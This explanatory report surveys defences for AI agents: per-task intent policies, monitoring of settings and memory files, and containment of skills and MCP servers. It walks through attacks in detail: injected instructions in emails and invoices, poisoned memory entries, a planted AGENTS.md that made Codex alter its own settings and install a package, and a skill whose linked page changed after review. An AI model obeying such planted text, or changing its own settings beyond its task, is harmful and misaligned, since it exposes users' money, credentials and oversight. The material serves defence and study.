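For the refund, the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first. It may then make one payment, to a sender and for an amount found in last week's transactions. If the only payment that week was 120 euros from Dana, the checks would come out like this:

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
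|---|---|---|
| Pay Dana 120 euros | Deny | The agent has not listed the transactions yet |
| List transactions | Allow | This is the only permitted first step |
| Pay an unknown account 120 euros | Deny | That account sent nothing last week |
| Pay Dana 1,200 euros | Deny | No payment of that amount came in |
| Pay Dana 120 euros | Allow | Sender and amount both match |
| Pay Dana 120 euros again | Deny | The policy permits one payment |

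Sometimes a call fits more than one step. If the user wants one email forwarded and another answered, the agent's first mailbox search could belong to either step. Sapien keeps both interpretations until a later call rules one out.

Anthropic's auto-mode classifier does not read tool results, because they may contain hostile instructions. It therefore can't verify an account number that appears only in an email. Sapien can compare that number with the expected one in code, without a model reading the email and perhaps obeying it. But if the policy for the Friday invoices takes the expected number from the invoice, a forged invoice will pass. The policy has to take it from the company's supplier records. The bookkeeper's request doesn't mention those records, so a developer would have to build that requirement in.

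Some checks can't be written as code. If a user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of some notes, a coded rule can restrict the recipient to Alice, but it can't determine whether the summary is faithful. For such cases, the policy can send a yes-or-no question to another model, which is given only the notes and the draft email. Hostile text in the notes might cause that model to answer wrongly, but the rule would still keep the email from going to anyone else.

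Sapien also trusts the tools' documentation, so a malicious MCP server's tool descriptions could mislead the policy writer.

### What Sapien costs and what it blocks

The team tested Sapien on two benchmarks:

- **AgentDojo** has 97 short tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking), each with 11 to 28 tools. Most tasks finish within five turns. AgentDojo also defines goals for an attacker, and pairing these with the user tasks in the same setting gives 949 attacks. Software decides whether a task succeeded by examining the agent's calls or the final state of the simulation.
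- **Toolathlon**, which *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) introduced, has 108 longer tasks that take dozens of turns. They involve 32 applications, including GitHub and Notion, with more than 600 tools. Most of the MCP servers come from community projects. Toolathlon has no attacks of its own, so the Sapien team wrote 212 that misuse the tools each task needs. One changes a job candidate's rejection into a "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback.

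Sapien rarely stopped an agent from finishing its work. Across four models from Google and Anthropic, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than they did without a policy. The team ran the full Toolathlon set only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy.

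Many failures came from wrong guesses about data the policy writer had not seen. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", taken from the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, the agent got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, the agent made an allowed call after only 31% of refusals, because Sapien had usually blocked the one call that would have completed the task.

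The larger drawback is the added time. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without. Short tasks slowed down more proportionally. AgentDojo tasks averaged 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 without. Writing the policy accounted for most of the added time. An extra two minutes matters little for a weekly invoice run, but a user who wants to send one quick email will notice the delay.

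The security test assumed that an attacker controls the agent completely and can fool a model on every yes-or-no question. It checked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. Its only favorable assumption was that the policy writer works correctly when its input contains no text from attackers.

| Test | Attacks | Allowlist rules out | Sapien rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
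| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon sample, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The remaining 5–7% on AgentDojo is the share of attacks that the policy would allow if the model had already followed the injected instructions. The attack success rate would be lower, because current models resist most injections. An allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks need a tool that the user's task does not. On Toolathlon, where the attacks use the task's own tools, an allowlist lets through about two thirds or more of them, and Sapien's advantage over it is much larger.

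The comparison somewhat favors Sapien, because the allowlist restricts only tool names. The evaluation did not include a policy that also fixes the arguments in advance but ignores earlier results, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from tracking the agent's progress and how much from checking arguments. Some of the spread between 62.5% and 85.0% may also be due to chance, because the Toolathlon sample has only 40 attacks per model.

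### Earlier systems and weaker policy writers

Two of Sapien's developers had already proposed policies for single tasks in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025). In their system, Conseca, a model writes a policy from the user's request and from context that the developer trusts, such as file names and colleagues' email addresses. Each rule comes with a plain-language reason that a person can check. The rules can limit an action's arguments, for example by allowing only recipients at the company's own domain, but they can't refer to what the agent finds later. In a trial of 20 tasks, the agent completed 12 on average with Conseca, 14 with no policy, and none under a fixed policy that banned all changes.

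CaMeL, also from 2025, controls the whole task. A model writes a program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs it while tracking where every value came from. Untrusted text can supply values but can't add steps. Because the program must anticipate the steps, the approach suits a bank transfer better than an open-ended investigation.

Progent, from the same year, checks individual tool calls against rules that a model writes and can revise as results come in. This makes it more flexible, but Tiffany and colleagues object that revising the rules exposes the model to tool results, which may be hostile. Zhou and Zhang (2026) write in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that Progent limits this risk by requiring approval before a policy can expand.

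All these systems depend on a model to produce sound output. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested what happens when that model is weak by running Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on a single computer. Without a defence, 16.7% of attacks succeeded, and agents completed 59.4% of tasks when not under attack.

Errors in a list of permissions tend to let attacks through, while errors in a program tend to keep the agent from finishing its task. With Progent's permission lists, 4.9% of attacks succeeded and task completion fell to 43.8%. Only one of the 15 models wrote policies that let no attack through. With CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but agents completed only 24.9% of tasks, largely because many of the programs would not run.

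In Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, fixed code makes the decision instead of the model. It allows a payment or message only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and every other detail that determines whom or what the action affects. None of the same 13,935 attack attempts succeeded, and agents completed 28.1% of tasks. For the refund, CapLite would have to ask the user to confirm the recipient and the amount, because the request names neither. The bookkeeper would have to confirm the same details for every invoice on Friday.

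We can't infer much about Sapien from these completion rates, because its developers tested it with much stronger models. But the rates suggest that a company running a small local model should not let that model write its own security policy.

### Intent certificates and ClawGuard

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, distinguish between having a standing permission and having a reason to use it. An integration may be allowed to export records because some workflows need it, but a request to summarise this month's records gives no reason to export them. Their gateway turns each request into a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted types of action, the records those actions may touch, limits on their effects and an expiry time.

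The gateway then hides the tools that the certificate does not cover and checks the arguments of every call to the tools that it does. A certificate can only narrow the agent's standing permissions, so a mistake by the model that writes it may leave the agent with more authority than the request justifies, but never more than it had before.

Each step of a longer job can get its own certificate. For "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", the first certificate allows only reading. The gateway issues a deletion certificate once the user has picked a record. It asks for clarification if the user's intent is unclear, and sends risky actions to a person as drafts.

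The test results are less encouraging than the design. Across 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, three open-weight models produced no harmful action that took effect, but the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts. In the 108 trials with legitimate requests, it completed none without a review step. It produced 36 drafts, and most of the other trials failed because the model wrote a malformed tool call. The absence of harmful actions is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a system that completes nothing would also do no harm.

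In a separate test of the certificates, the models correctly identified the type of action, such as deletion, in 73% to 85% of requests, but the exact records in only 18% to 58%. According to the team's recalculation, stricter limits on records and amounts would have removed all 40 unsafe drafts, but would also have cut the share of legitimate requests that reached a draft from 33% to 14%.

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks the user to check the rules the agent must follow. Before any tool runs, the agent's own model proposes rules that list the commands, files and internet addresses the task needs, and the user can edit them before they take effect. A fixed set of company rules, such as a ban on reading stored passwords, always overrides the proposed ones. During the task, ClawGuard blocks what the rules forbid and asks the user about anything they don't mention.

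| | Sapien | Intent certificates | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy limits | Order of calls, arguments, use of earlier results | Types of action, records, size of the effect | Commands, files, internet addresses |
| How it takes account of new information | Checks against stored results | A new certificate for the next step | Questions to the user |
| Who resolves an unclear case | The agent, by trying another call | The user or a reviewer | The user |

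Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard in OpenClaw with five models. It helped little against attacks hidden in web pages and documents, because the models already resisted at least 92% of them. Malicious skills and MCP servers were more dangerous. On three benchmarks of such attacks, ClawGuard raised the average share that failed from 57% to 87%, from 62% to 90%, and from 76% to 94%.

In these security tests, the team automatically rejected every action that needed approval. Real users approve most permission prompts, so protection in daily use would probably be lower. Rejecting every such action also reduced agents' success on legitimate web, operating-system and coding tasks to 87.4% of the normal rate. Allowing up to three approvals per task raised that to 95.1%. Success fell most on web tasks, since an agent often can't tell in advance which sites it will need.

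### Does the action fit the agent's job?

An employee who asks the office assistant to pay a phone bill has made a perfectly clear request, and Sapien would write a policy that allows it. To catch this, a check needs a description of the assistant's job. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, propose such a description, which they call an Intent Profile. The team, at Microsoft, derives it from three sources, in order of precedence:

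1. **The organisation's policies**, such as rules on compliance and acceptable use.
2. **The role**, meaning the responsibilities and limits of the job that the agent does.
3. **The developer's configuration**, including the agent's instructions and tools.

A lower source can add detail where a higher one leaves a matter open, but it can't authorise anything that a higher one prohibits. If company policy bans payments to private individuals, a developer's instruction to "pay any bill the user submits" does not lift the ban. The check compares the user's request with the profile and does not treat the request as one of the sources.

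The profile has five dimensions: the agent's purpose, the tasks it may do, the tools it may use and under what conditions, the data it may use, and the behaviour it must refuse or refer to someone. A model extracts the profile once for each agent, and again only when the policies or the configuration change.

Copty and colleagues tested whether a profile helps a model sort requests before the agent acts. They generated 887 test cases for 35 imaginary agents and labeled each request as benign, innocently out of scope, a deliberate attempt to misuse the agent for something else ("abusive"), or an outright attack. They scored the results with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the four classes equally. A class's F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most of the cases in that class and is usually right when it assigns that label.

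| What the classifier received | Macro-F1, all four classes | F1, out-of-scope requests |
|---|---|---|
| The request and conversation only | 43% | 2% |
| The same, with the original policies and configuration | 45% | 8% |
| The same, with the Intent Profile | 79% | 76% |

The gap between the last two rows is surprising because the profile contains no information that the policies and configuration lack, yet it raised the score by 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 29.5 to 39). Most of the improvement came from harmless-looking requests that were outside the agent's job, which the classifier had previously labelled benign. Presumably it helps to work out the boundaries beforehand instead of leaving the classifier to find them in the documents.

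The size of the gain may not carry over to real companies. The team wrote the organisation's policies as short summaries, whereas real policies are scattered across many documents and contradict each other. Language models also wrote and vetted the test cases, although human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 labels they checked. Only about a quarter of the cases were benign, a far smaller share than most agents would see.

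A score of 79% is too low for automatic blocking in any case. In a further experiment, the team used the profile to rewrite or block the text that reaches the agent. The share of attacks that the agent fully refused rose from 44% to 66%, but the share of benign requests that it fully carried out fell from 97% to 91%. Those were simulated responses, not real actions. (The profile can also help to judge a finished task, which is a matter for anomaly detection.)

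### Where the user's intent is a poor guide

A vague request produces a loose policy. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of "handle my inbox", which could justify almost anything an email tool can do. Even "reply to Bob" is ambiguous if two people called Bob have written, and one of them may be an attacker. Sapien permits a reply to either. The system can ask the user, as Zhu and Wang's gateway does when its confidence is low, but asking too often will wear people out. For recurring tasks, a company can define the terms once. For example, "this week's invoices" could mean those that match an open purchase order, so that a forged invoice from an unknown company never counts as part of the task.

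None of these systems can reliably catch a user who asks for the wrong thing. If the bookkeeper names the wrong supplier, the payment is permitted, matches the request and fits the assistant's job. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*From Intent to Execution Grant*, 2026) make the same point about their own specification, which ties each approval to one exact action. The specification can prove that a payment is consistent with the recorded intent, but not that the record is what the person meant. Tiffany and colleagues suggest a separate confirmation step for costly or irreversible actions. This step would help most if it showed the bookkeeper something not in the request, such as the supplier's full name and the date of the last payment.

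Delegated instructions are even harder to check, because a request like "do the tasks on my to-do list" does not show which actions are appropriate. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledged this limit in Conseca, using the example of a manager's email full of tasks. A cautious policy blocks legitimate work. In one AgentDojo task of this kind, the allowlist left out the email tool because the user had not mentioned sending anything, and the agent failed when a task on the list required a reply.

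Sapien leaves part of the policy blank at first and only lets the agent fetch the to-do list. After the agent fetches it, the policy writer reads the list as if the user had typed it and fills in the blank part with rules for those tasks. In the same AgentDojo task, the new rules let the agent email only the sender of the list.

This works if only the user can edit the list. Anyone else who can edit it can add a task, and the resulting policy will allow that task. Zhou and Zhang therefore distinguish information that helps to carry out a decision from authority to make one. If the user asks for a report to be sent to Alice, the agent may take her address from a company directory, but an instruction in a document to copy in Bob does not authorize the agent to add him. A user can also grant limited authority in advance, for example by authorizing any task on the manager's list except payments.

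The largest remaining gap is harm done through calls that the policy rightly permits. Of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning, which fixed rules can't judge. The harm was usually in what the agent wrote. With the altered interview summary, for example, the agent was supposed to write the file, but its contents were wrong. ClawGuard had the same weakness with skills that bias a report or a score without using any forbidden tool. To detect this, a reader has to compare the result with the source, and for a hiring decision that reader should be a person.

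Actions are harder to check against the user's intent when an agent's tools are broad. The arguments of a payment tool show what the payment will do, but a tool that runs any Python program has no arguments that show this as clearly. The Sapien team disabled the Python tool in its Toolathlon tests for this reason. A company that wants precise intent policies should give its agents narrow tools where it can.

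Calls that are harmless individually can also exceed the user's limit when combined. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and hands the job to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. Both helpers stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Retrying after a timeout can also cause a duplicate purchase if the first one went through. They propose a shared record in which part of the limit is reserved before each purchase. Wu and colleagues' prototype enforces a related rule that each approval works only once. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval produced exactly one transfer.

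A single-use approval does not help if the agent responds to the timeout by requesting a new approval, perhaps for two smaller payments. The record needs an identifier that stays the same however the agent splits or repeats the payment. For the Friday run, the invoice number would work.

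## How are changes to settings and memory caught?

An intent policy expires with its task, but some files affect every task an agent does. If someone adds a line to the office assistant's instruction file on Monday to exempt small invoices from the purchase-order check, the assistant will read it before Friday's payments and every later run. Configuration monitoring compares these files with an approved baseline, so a person or program can deal with an unwanted change before the agent acts on it.

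### Files that carry over between sessions

| What carries over | Example | What a harmful change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | Claude Code's settings.json | Let an action run without the approval it used to need |
| Registered MCP servers | The list in Codex's config.toml | Start another program with every session |
| Instruction files | AGENTS.md in Codex, CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, SOUL.md in OpenClaw | Give the model an attacker's standing orders |
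| Stored memory | MEMORY.md in OpenClaw and Claude Code | Supply a false fact or an invented habit to later tasks |
| Scheduled jobs | Heartbeat instructions, which an agent follows at regular intervals | Make the agent act when nobody has asked for anything |
| Credentials | OpenClaw's credentials folder | Connect the agent to the wrong account |

Many agent settings and memories are stored in plain text files. *Bad Memory* (2026) and *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) both describe agents that read these files as part of their context. Some files apply to only one project folder. A machine-wide file deserves closer attention because every later session loads it, whichever folder the user opens.

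Someone who reads a credential file can misuse the credentials without changing the file. OpenClaw keeps access tokens and keys in unencrypted files, as Huang (2026) notes in *OpenClaw Threat Model*, and its built-in audit warns if other users of the machine can read the folder. Check Point Research, a security company's research group, found that developers had accidentally included Claude Code's local settings file in 428 of about 46,500 published software packages. About one in 13 of those files held working credentials, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*. A monitor should therefore track who can open a credential file, and its baseline should keep only a hash of the contents, because a second copy of a password could also be stolen.

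### Why one bad write lasts

A planted instruction in an email affects the agent only while the email is in the prompt. If the agent copies the instruction into its memory, the harness may keep adding it to the prompt for weeks. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that the attacker needs only one successful write. Routine clean-up may not remove the instruction. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps its automatic memory until the user or the agent edits or deletes it.

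*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after an agent stores a rule from outside content in its memory. In one of its 288 cases, an imported note tells the agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The researchers then remove the note, open a new session and ask for a routine summary. Across four combinations of agent and model, agents that had stored such a rule followed it in 59% to 76% of later sessions. In 56% of cases, on average, the agent followed the rule, completed the task and showed no sign of trouble.

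Those rates exclude cases in which the agent never stored the rule, and the first task had explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention. The rates therefore measure how much harm a stored rule does, not how often the whole attack succeeds. Judging by them, a user who checks only whether the summary arrived will usually miss the problem.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in a live system. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, they connected OpenClaw to working Gmail and Stripe accounts and tried to make it do 12 harmful things, such as issuing an unauthorised refund. With unaltered files, an average of 24.6% of attempts succeeded across four models. After the team altered the agent's memory, identity files or skills, the average rose to between 64% and 74%. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, rose from 10% to between 33% and 55%. All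 four models are now several releases old.

### From inventory to alarm

Monitoring a settings file takes six steps:

1. **Inventory.** The company lists every file that shapes the agent, which sessions load it and who may change it.
2. **Approved baseline.** A person reviews the current contents, and the monitor stores a copy where the agent cannot write. If the review misses an entry that an attacker has already added, the monitor will treat it as normal.
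3. **Cryptographic hash.** The monitor computes a fingerprint of the approved version.
4. **Change event.** The operating system reports that a program has written to the file, or a scheduled check finds that the hash no longer matches.
5. **Comparison of meaning.** The monitor works out what the change lets the agent do.
6. **Approval or alarm.** An authorised person accepts the new version as the baseline, or the monitor raises an alarm and keeps the change from taking effect.

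The fifth step matters because a hash changes as much for a corrected typo as for a new payment tool. *KYA* (2026), a proposed trust layer for agents, hashes 18 fields that affect policy, including the tools, the model and the access level, instead of the whole file, so fewer trivial edits change the hash. When the hash does change, it gives an operator a list of the fields that differ. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) tested a comparison of this kind by making random changes to agents' declared powers, such as adding a tool, widening a permission, disabling logging or removing an approval step. It detected every change, but all of them were to fields that its own format records, so the result is little evidence that it would detect subtler ones.

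Suppose the office assistant's machine-wide settings file registers two MCP servers, one for the bank and one for the ledger. On Tuesday afternoon the operating system reports a write to the file, and the new hash does not match. The monitor reads both versions and compares them:

| Setting | Approved version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | Bank, ledger | Bank, ledger, "document helper" |
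| Command that starts the new server | None | Downloads and runs a package from a public library |
| Payments to new accounts | Ask the bookkeeper | Ask the bookkeeper |

Nothing has changed in the payment rule, but from now on an unknown program will start with every session and run with the user's permissions. The monitor also finds that the assistant itself wrote the entry, while working on a request to sort some downloaded invoices. Sorting invoices does not require a new server. The monitor therefore blocks the server from starting and shows the administrator the added lines. (Putting the old file back is a matter for remediation.)

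If the administrator approves the server, the approval should cover that exact command and package version. Check Point Research found in 2025 that Codex tied trust to a settings file's location instead of its contents, so someone could replace an approved entry later without triggering a new prompt. Even an exact match won't catch a change to the program behind an approved server, because the settings hash stays the same. A company can also prevent some of these changes with a Codex feature, recommended by the security company PromptArmor, that lets administrators restrict everyone in an organisation to approved servers and start-up commands.

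Changes to instruction files are harder to assess because the files are written in ordinary language. Software can show which lines of AGENTS.md are new but not what they will make the agent do. Google Cloud uses VirusTotal's Code Insight to work out what such files are meant to do, but it can make the same errors as any scanner that relies on a language model. If a file changes only a few times a month, a person can review most changes instead.

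NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* recommends protecting files such as AGENTS.md with the security software that companies already run on their computers. Its testers had shown that a malicious software library could alter AGENTS.md and redirect Codex. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk, since an attacker with a malicious library in the project can already run code there. That is true of the first intrusion, but the altered file may remain after the developer removes the library.

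### SecureClaw

SecureClaw, a security product for OpenClaw, is a working example of a monitor. According to Adversa AI's *SECURECLAW*, it stores SHA-256 hashes of five files that define the agent's identity and rules (SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, TOOLS.md, SECURITY.md and AGENTS.md) and checks the files against them every 12 hours. A separate plugin monitors OpenClaw's configuration for unauthorised changes.

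Adversa AI advertises that owners will know of tampering "within minutes", but a 12-hour schedule can't ensure that by itself. If a change is made at a random time, the next check is six hours away on average, and the Friday invoice run could be over by then. The file list also leaves out MEMORY.md and USER.md, both of which Wang, Tu and colleagues used in their attacks.

The file check is part of SecureClaw's skill, and the configuration monitor is part of its plugin. Adversa AI describes the plugin as code that injected text cannot override. A skill depends more on the agent's cooperation. In the OpenClaw tests, a different security skill had little effect unless the harness loaded it at the start of the session, because the agent did not use it on its own. A company that installs SecureClaw should have the operating system's scheduler, not the agent, start the file check. Adversa AI's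 page includes no independent test of SecureClaw's detection rate and compares the product only with rivals' feature lists.

### The Forever Security case

In October 2026, the company Forever Security described an attack on a customer's computer in which its software had stopped a coding agent from installing a malicious package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reported that the instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, disguised as engineering guidelines. Nobody knew how the file got there, but a website can save a file to that folder without the user's approval.

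The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, reproduced the attack on test machines. When they opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings and then installed the package. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the malicious package. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that Codex had registered a new server in its machine-wide settings file. Every later session in any folder would load that server, so deleting the planted file would not have ended the attack.

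Claude Code was harder to fool. When the researchers tested it with a different file, which they wrote themselves, it made a settings change that exposed the user's login token about half the time.

A monitor could have caught this attack when AGENTS.md appeared in a folder where no developer keeps one, or when the settings file changed. A check every 12 hours would probably have been too late, since Codex changed the settings and installed the package in the same session. A sandbox that made the settings file read-only would have prevented Codex from changing it.

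Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Codex follows such a file only in a folder the user trusts, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Weizman said of trust prompts that "everyone just hits 'Trust'", because an agent is useless in a project without it. A prompt that shows one new server and its start-up command gives the user something specific to refuse.

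Forever sells agent monitoring, so it benefits from alarm about such attacks, and the case involves one customer. Exposure seems common, though. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 starts of Claude Code from there. The researchers mainly recommend free precautions, which are to avoid starting agents in that folder, read any instruction file you didn't write, and check the agent's settings for servers and web addresses you didn't add. Anyone who finds a planted file should also replace their login token.

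### Settings that users loosen themselves

Users also weaken settings themselves, with no attacker involved. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. It also reported that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing a general tool such as Python, which permits almost as much. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

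Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and they support its case. They don't show how much of this was careless, since bypassing the checks can be reasonable inside a sandbox that holds nothing of value. But a rule that someone wrote for one afternoon's tedious work stays in the file until someone removes it. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

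A monitor that checks only for unauthorised edits would accept all these changes, because the user made them. If it also updates its baseline each time, it will miss a large change made through many small exceptions. The company therefore also needs to compare the current settings with a fixed minimum that no user can lower. Temporary rules can have an expiry date. KYA also records how much human review each run received and flags agents whose declared setting no longer matches.

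### Why memory needs different checks

A settings file should change only when someone decides to change it, but memory changes whenever the agent learns something. If the office assistant saves ten notes a day, a hash check on its memory file will raise an alarm every day, almost always over something harmless. Hashes can still show that someone has edited an old note outside the harness, but they can't show whether a new note is true or whether its author had authority to set rules.

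Blocking all changes would also stop the useful ones. Wang, Tu and colleagues tried instructing the agent to be careful with its memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval before writing to them. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%. But the share of legitimate updates, such as recording a refund policy, that got through also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. The models had mostly stopped writing to the files rather than telling good changes from bad. An owner could approve the waiting updates, but would then have to review every note the agent tries to save.

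Write rules are more selective because they define what the agent may store and on whose word. To write them, a company has to know how text gets into memory. Dash and colleagues identify four ways:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something.
- It applies a standing policy, such as "save important information", to what it reads.
- It summarises a long conversation to save space and keeps the summary.
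- It turns a finished task into a reusable skill.

Allowing the agent to save only what the user has told it to remember covers the first two routes. The harness has to control the other two separately, for example by excluding outside text from the summary.

Dash and colleagues tested attacks on OpenClaw and on Hermes, an agent that saves more freely, using the same open-weight model in both. OpenClaw stored 34% of the planted instructions and later acted on 17% of those it had stored. Hermes stored 67% and acted on 65%. Combining the two rates for each type of attack, about 5% of attempts changed OpenClaw's later behaviour and about 43% changed Hermes's. Retrieval explains part of the gap. Hermes puts its stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw in this test looked up a memory only when the agent searched for it. (Wang, Tu and colleagues describe OpenClaw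 loading its main memory file every time, so the version or set-up may matter.)

Agents that save nearly everything are even easier to poison. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent disguised emails to five kinds of assistant. One email falsely reported a colleague's new address. The assistants stored about 98% of the planted memories, and about 60% influenced a later task. The researchers' defence is stricter about what the agent saves and checks each memory again when the agent retrieves it. They report that it sharply reduced the attack's success while making the agent only slightly less useful.

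Ordinary injection filters catch only some attempts to poison an agent's memory. The best of four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 68% of the attempts and flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of attempts that contained a recognisable command or pattern, but only 42% of those that looked like an ordinary fact. Retraining it for memory attacks did not help. Checking memories one at a time can also miss attacks that depend on several entries that each look plausible, like some of those in *MemPoison* (2026).

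### Labels that follow a memory

A provenance label records where a memory came from, so the harness does not have to judge from the wording whether to trust it. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) proposes that the harness attach the label when it saves the memory, based on the channel the text arrived on. Under this scheme, the agent may act on information from the user or a trusted tool, and may use its own notes to inform its answers. It may not take a consequential action, such as making a payment or changing a setting, based on text from outside.

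The label also passes to anything the agent derives from the text. Suppose an email announces that a supplier has changed banks, and the assistant saves this in its own words. The note now reads like the assistant's own knowledge, but it keeps the email's "untrusted" label. When the assistant tries to pay the new account on Friday, the harness makes three checks:

1. Did the account number come from untrusted memory? If not, the payment may go ahead.
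2. If so, do at least two independent trusted sources confirm the number, such as the company's supplier register and the bank? Several emails that repeat the claim do not count.
3. If they don't, has the bookkeeper authorised this exact payment? The authorisation works once, for one account and one amount.

If all three checks fail to clear the payment, the harness blocks it.

In Louck's benchmark, no attack succeeded against this scheme with any of eight leading models, and legitimate tasks still worked. Attacks that disguised where a memory came from succeeded up to 68% of the time against other types of defence. Louck also used a program to check every possible state of a small formal model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. The check proved that untrusted memory in this model cannot cause a consequential action without trusted confirmation or the user's authorisation.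 A further argument, partly done by hand, extends the result to larger systems.

The proof relies on the labels being right. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the harness will still label the tool's output as trusted, which is why the scheme requires two sources. An untrusted memory can still slant a written answer, such as a recommendation about which supplier to use, because the scheme controls only actions.

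A company can combine labels with a waiting area for new memories. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a design in which the harness holds notes from untrusted sources as candidates and promotes them to trusted memory only as short, structured entries with little authority. The agent loses some useful detail, but for the office assistant that would often be acceptable. It could remember that a supplier prefers email, while the account number stays in the supplier register, where a change needs the bookkeeper's approval.

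## How are installed extensions contained?

Extension shielding limits what an installed extension can read, run and contact, whatever a scan found, because the extension can still do harm after the scan. A company that has scanned its invoice-matching skill and recorded the hash knows what the files contained on that day. But the publisher can later release a new version, a web page that the skill has the agent read can change, or a condition that never arose in the scan can trigger different behaviour.

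### A link that changed after review

On 22 June 2026, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of the security company AIR published "The Story of Skills", a report on a skill they had built to test this weakness. Hoppe (2026) traced the demonstration from that report to the records it left on GitHub in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*. The skill offered to build a landing page and sent the agent to an outside site for setup instructions. A popular marketplace accepted it, and every scanner AIR tried marked it safe. AIR then replaced the linked page with one that told the agent to download and run a script.

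The script only sent AIR the user's email address. Hoppe read the skill file, which was still available in September, and found no malicious lines. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but The Hacker News (2026) points out that nobody has confirmed the number and that AIR was about to launch its own marketplace of vetted skills. The weakness is real regardless, and Anthropic's documentation had already warned that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the pages can change after someone has vetted the skill.

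Many skills depend on outside material. PromptArmor found external packages or web addresses in half of the skills it studied. AIR (2026) counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that relied on untrusted outside sources for instructions. In another AIR study, described in Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, 925 live skills relied on dead links whose addresses AIR was able to register. Honest publishers could have left those links in place through carelessness about addresses they no longer controlled. All these figures come from companies that sell protection or, in Sequoia's case, invest in one. A link is not a flaw in itself, since a skill for tax returns, for example, should probably look up the current rates.

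### Signing and pinning

A publisher's signature lets users check that nobody has altered a package since the publisher signed it. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a separate signature file that covers the whole skill folder, including scripts and reference files, because a change to any of them could change what the agent does. NVIDIA adds that many marketplaces can identify who uploaded a skill, but few let users verify the files they downloaded.

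A valid signature doesn't mean the contents are safe. A dishonest publisher can sign a malicious skill, and an attacker who breaks into an honest publisher's build system may get a malicious release signed. A signature on AIR's skill would have stayed valid throughout, because the linked page was never part of the package.

Version pinning keeps an agent on a fixed release of an extension, so an update cannot arrive unnoticed. It matters most for MCP servers, because many users set them to "@latest", which fetches the newest version every time the agent loads the server. Skills are usually static files that someone has to update by hand. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* takes this comparison from a white paper by Noma Security, which sells protection for agents.

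A pinned version also keeps its flaws. The security company Straiker tracks 17,651 MCP servers and lists at least one known vulnerability for 4,242 of them (24%). Someone therefore has to follow the security advisories and update the pin when a fix comes out. Pinning also can't prevent changes to a server that runs on its operator's own computers, because the operator can change the code at any time. Amazon's Alexa voice assistant had the same problem. NC State (2021) reported that researchers published an Alexa skill, waited for Amazon to approve it, and then changed its code to request more information from users.

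### Binding the review to what the agent loads

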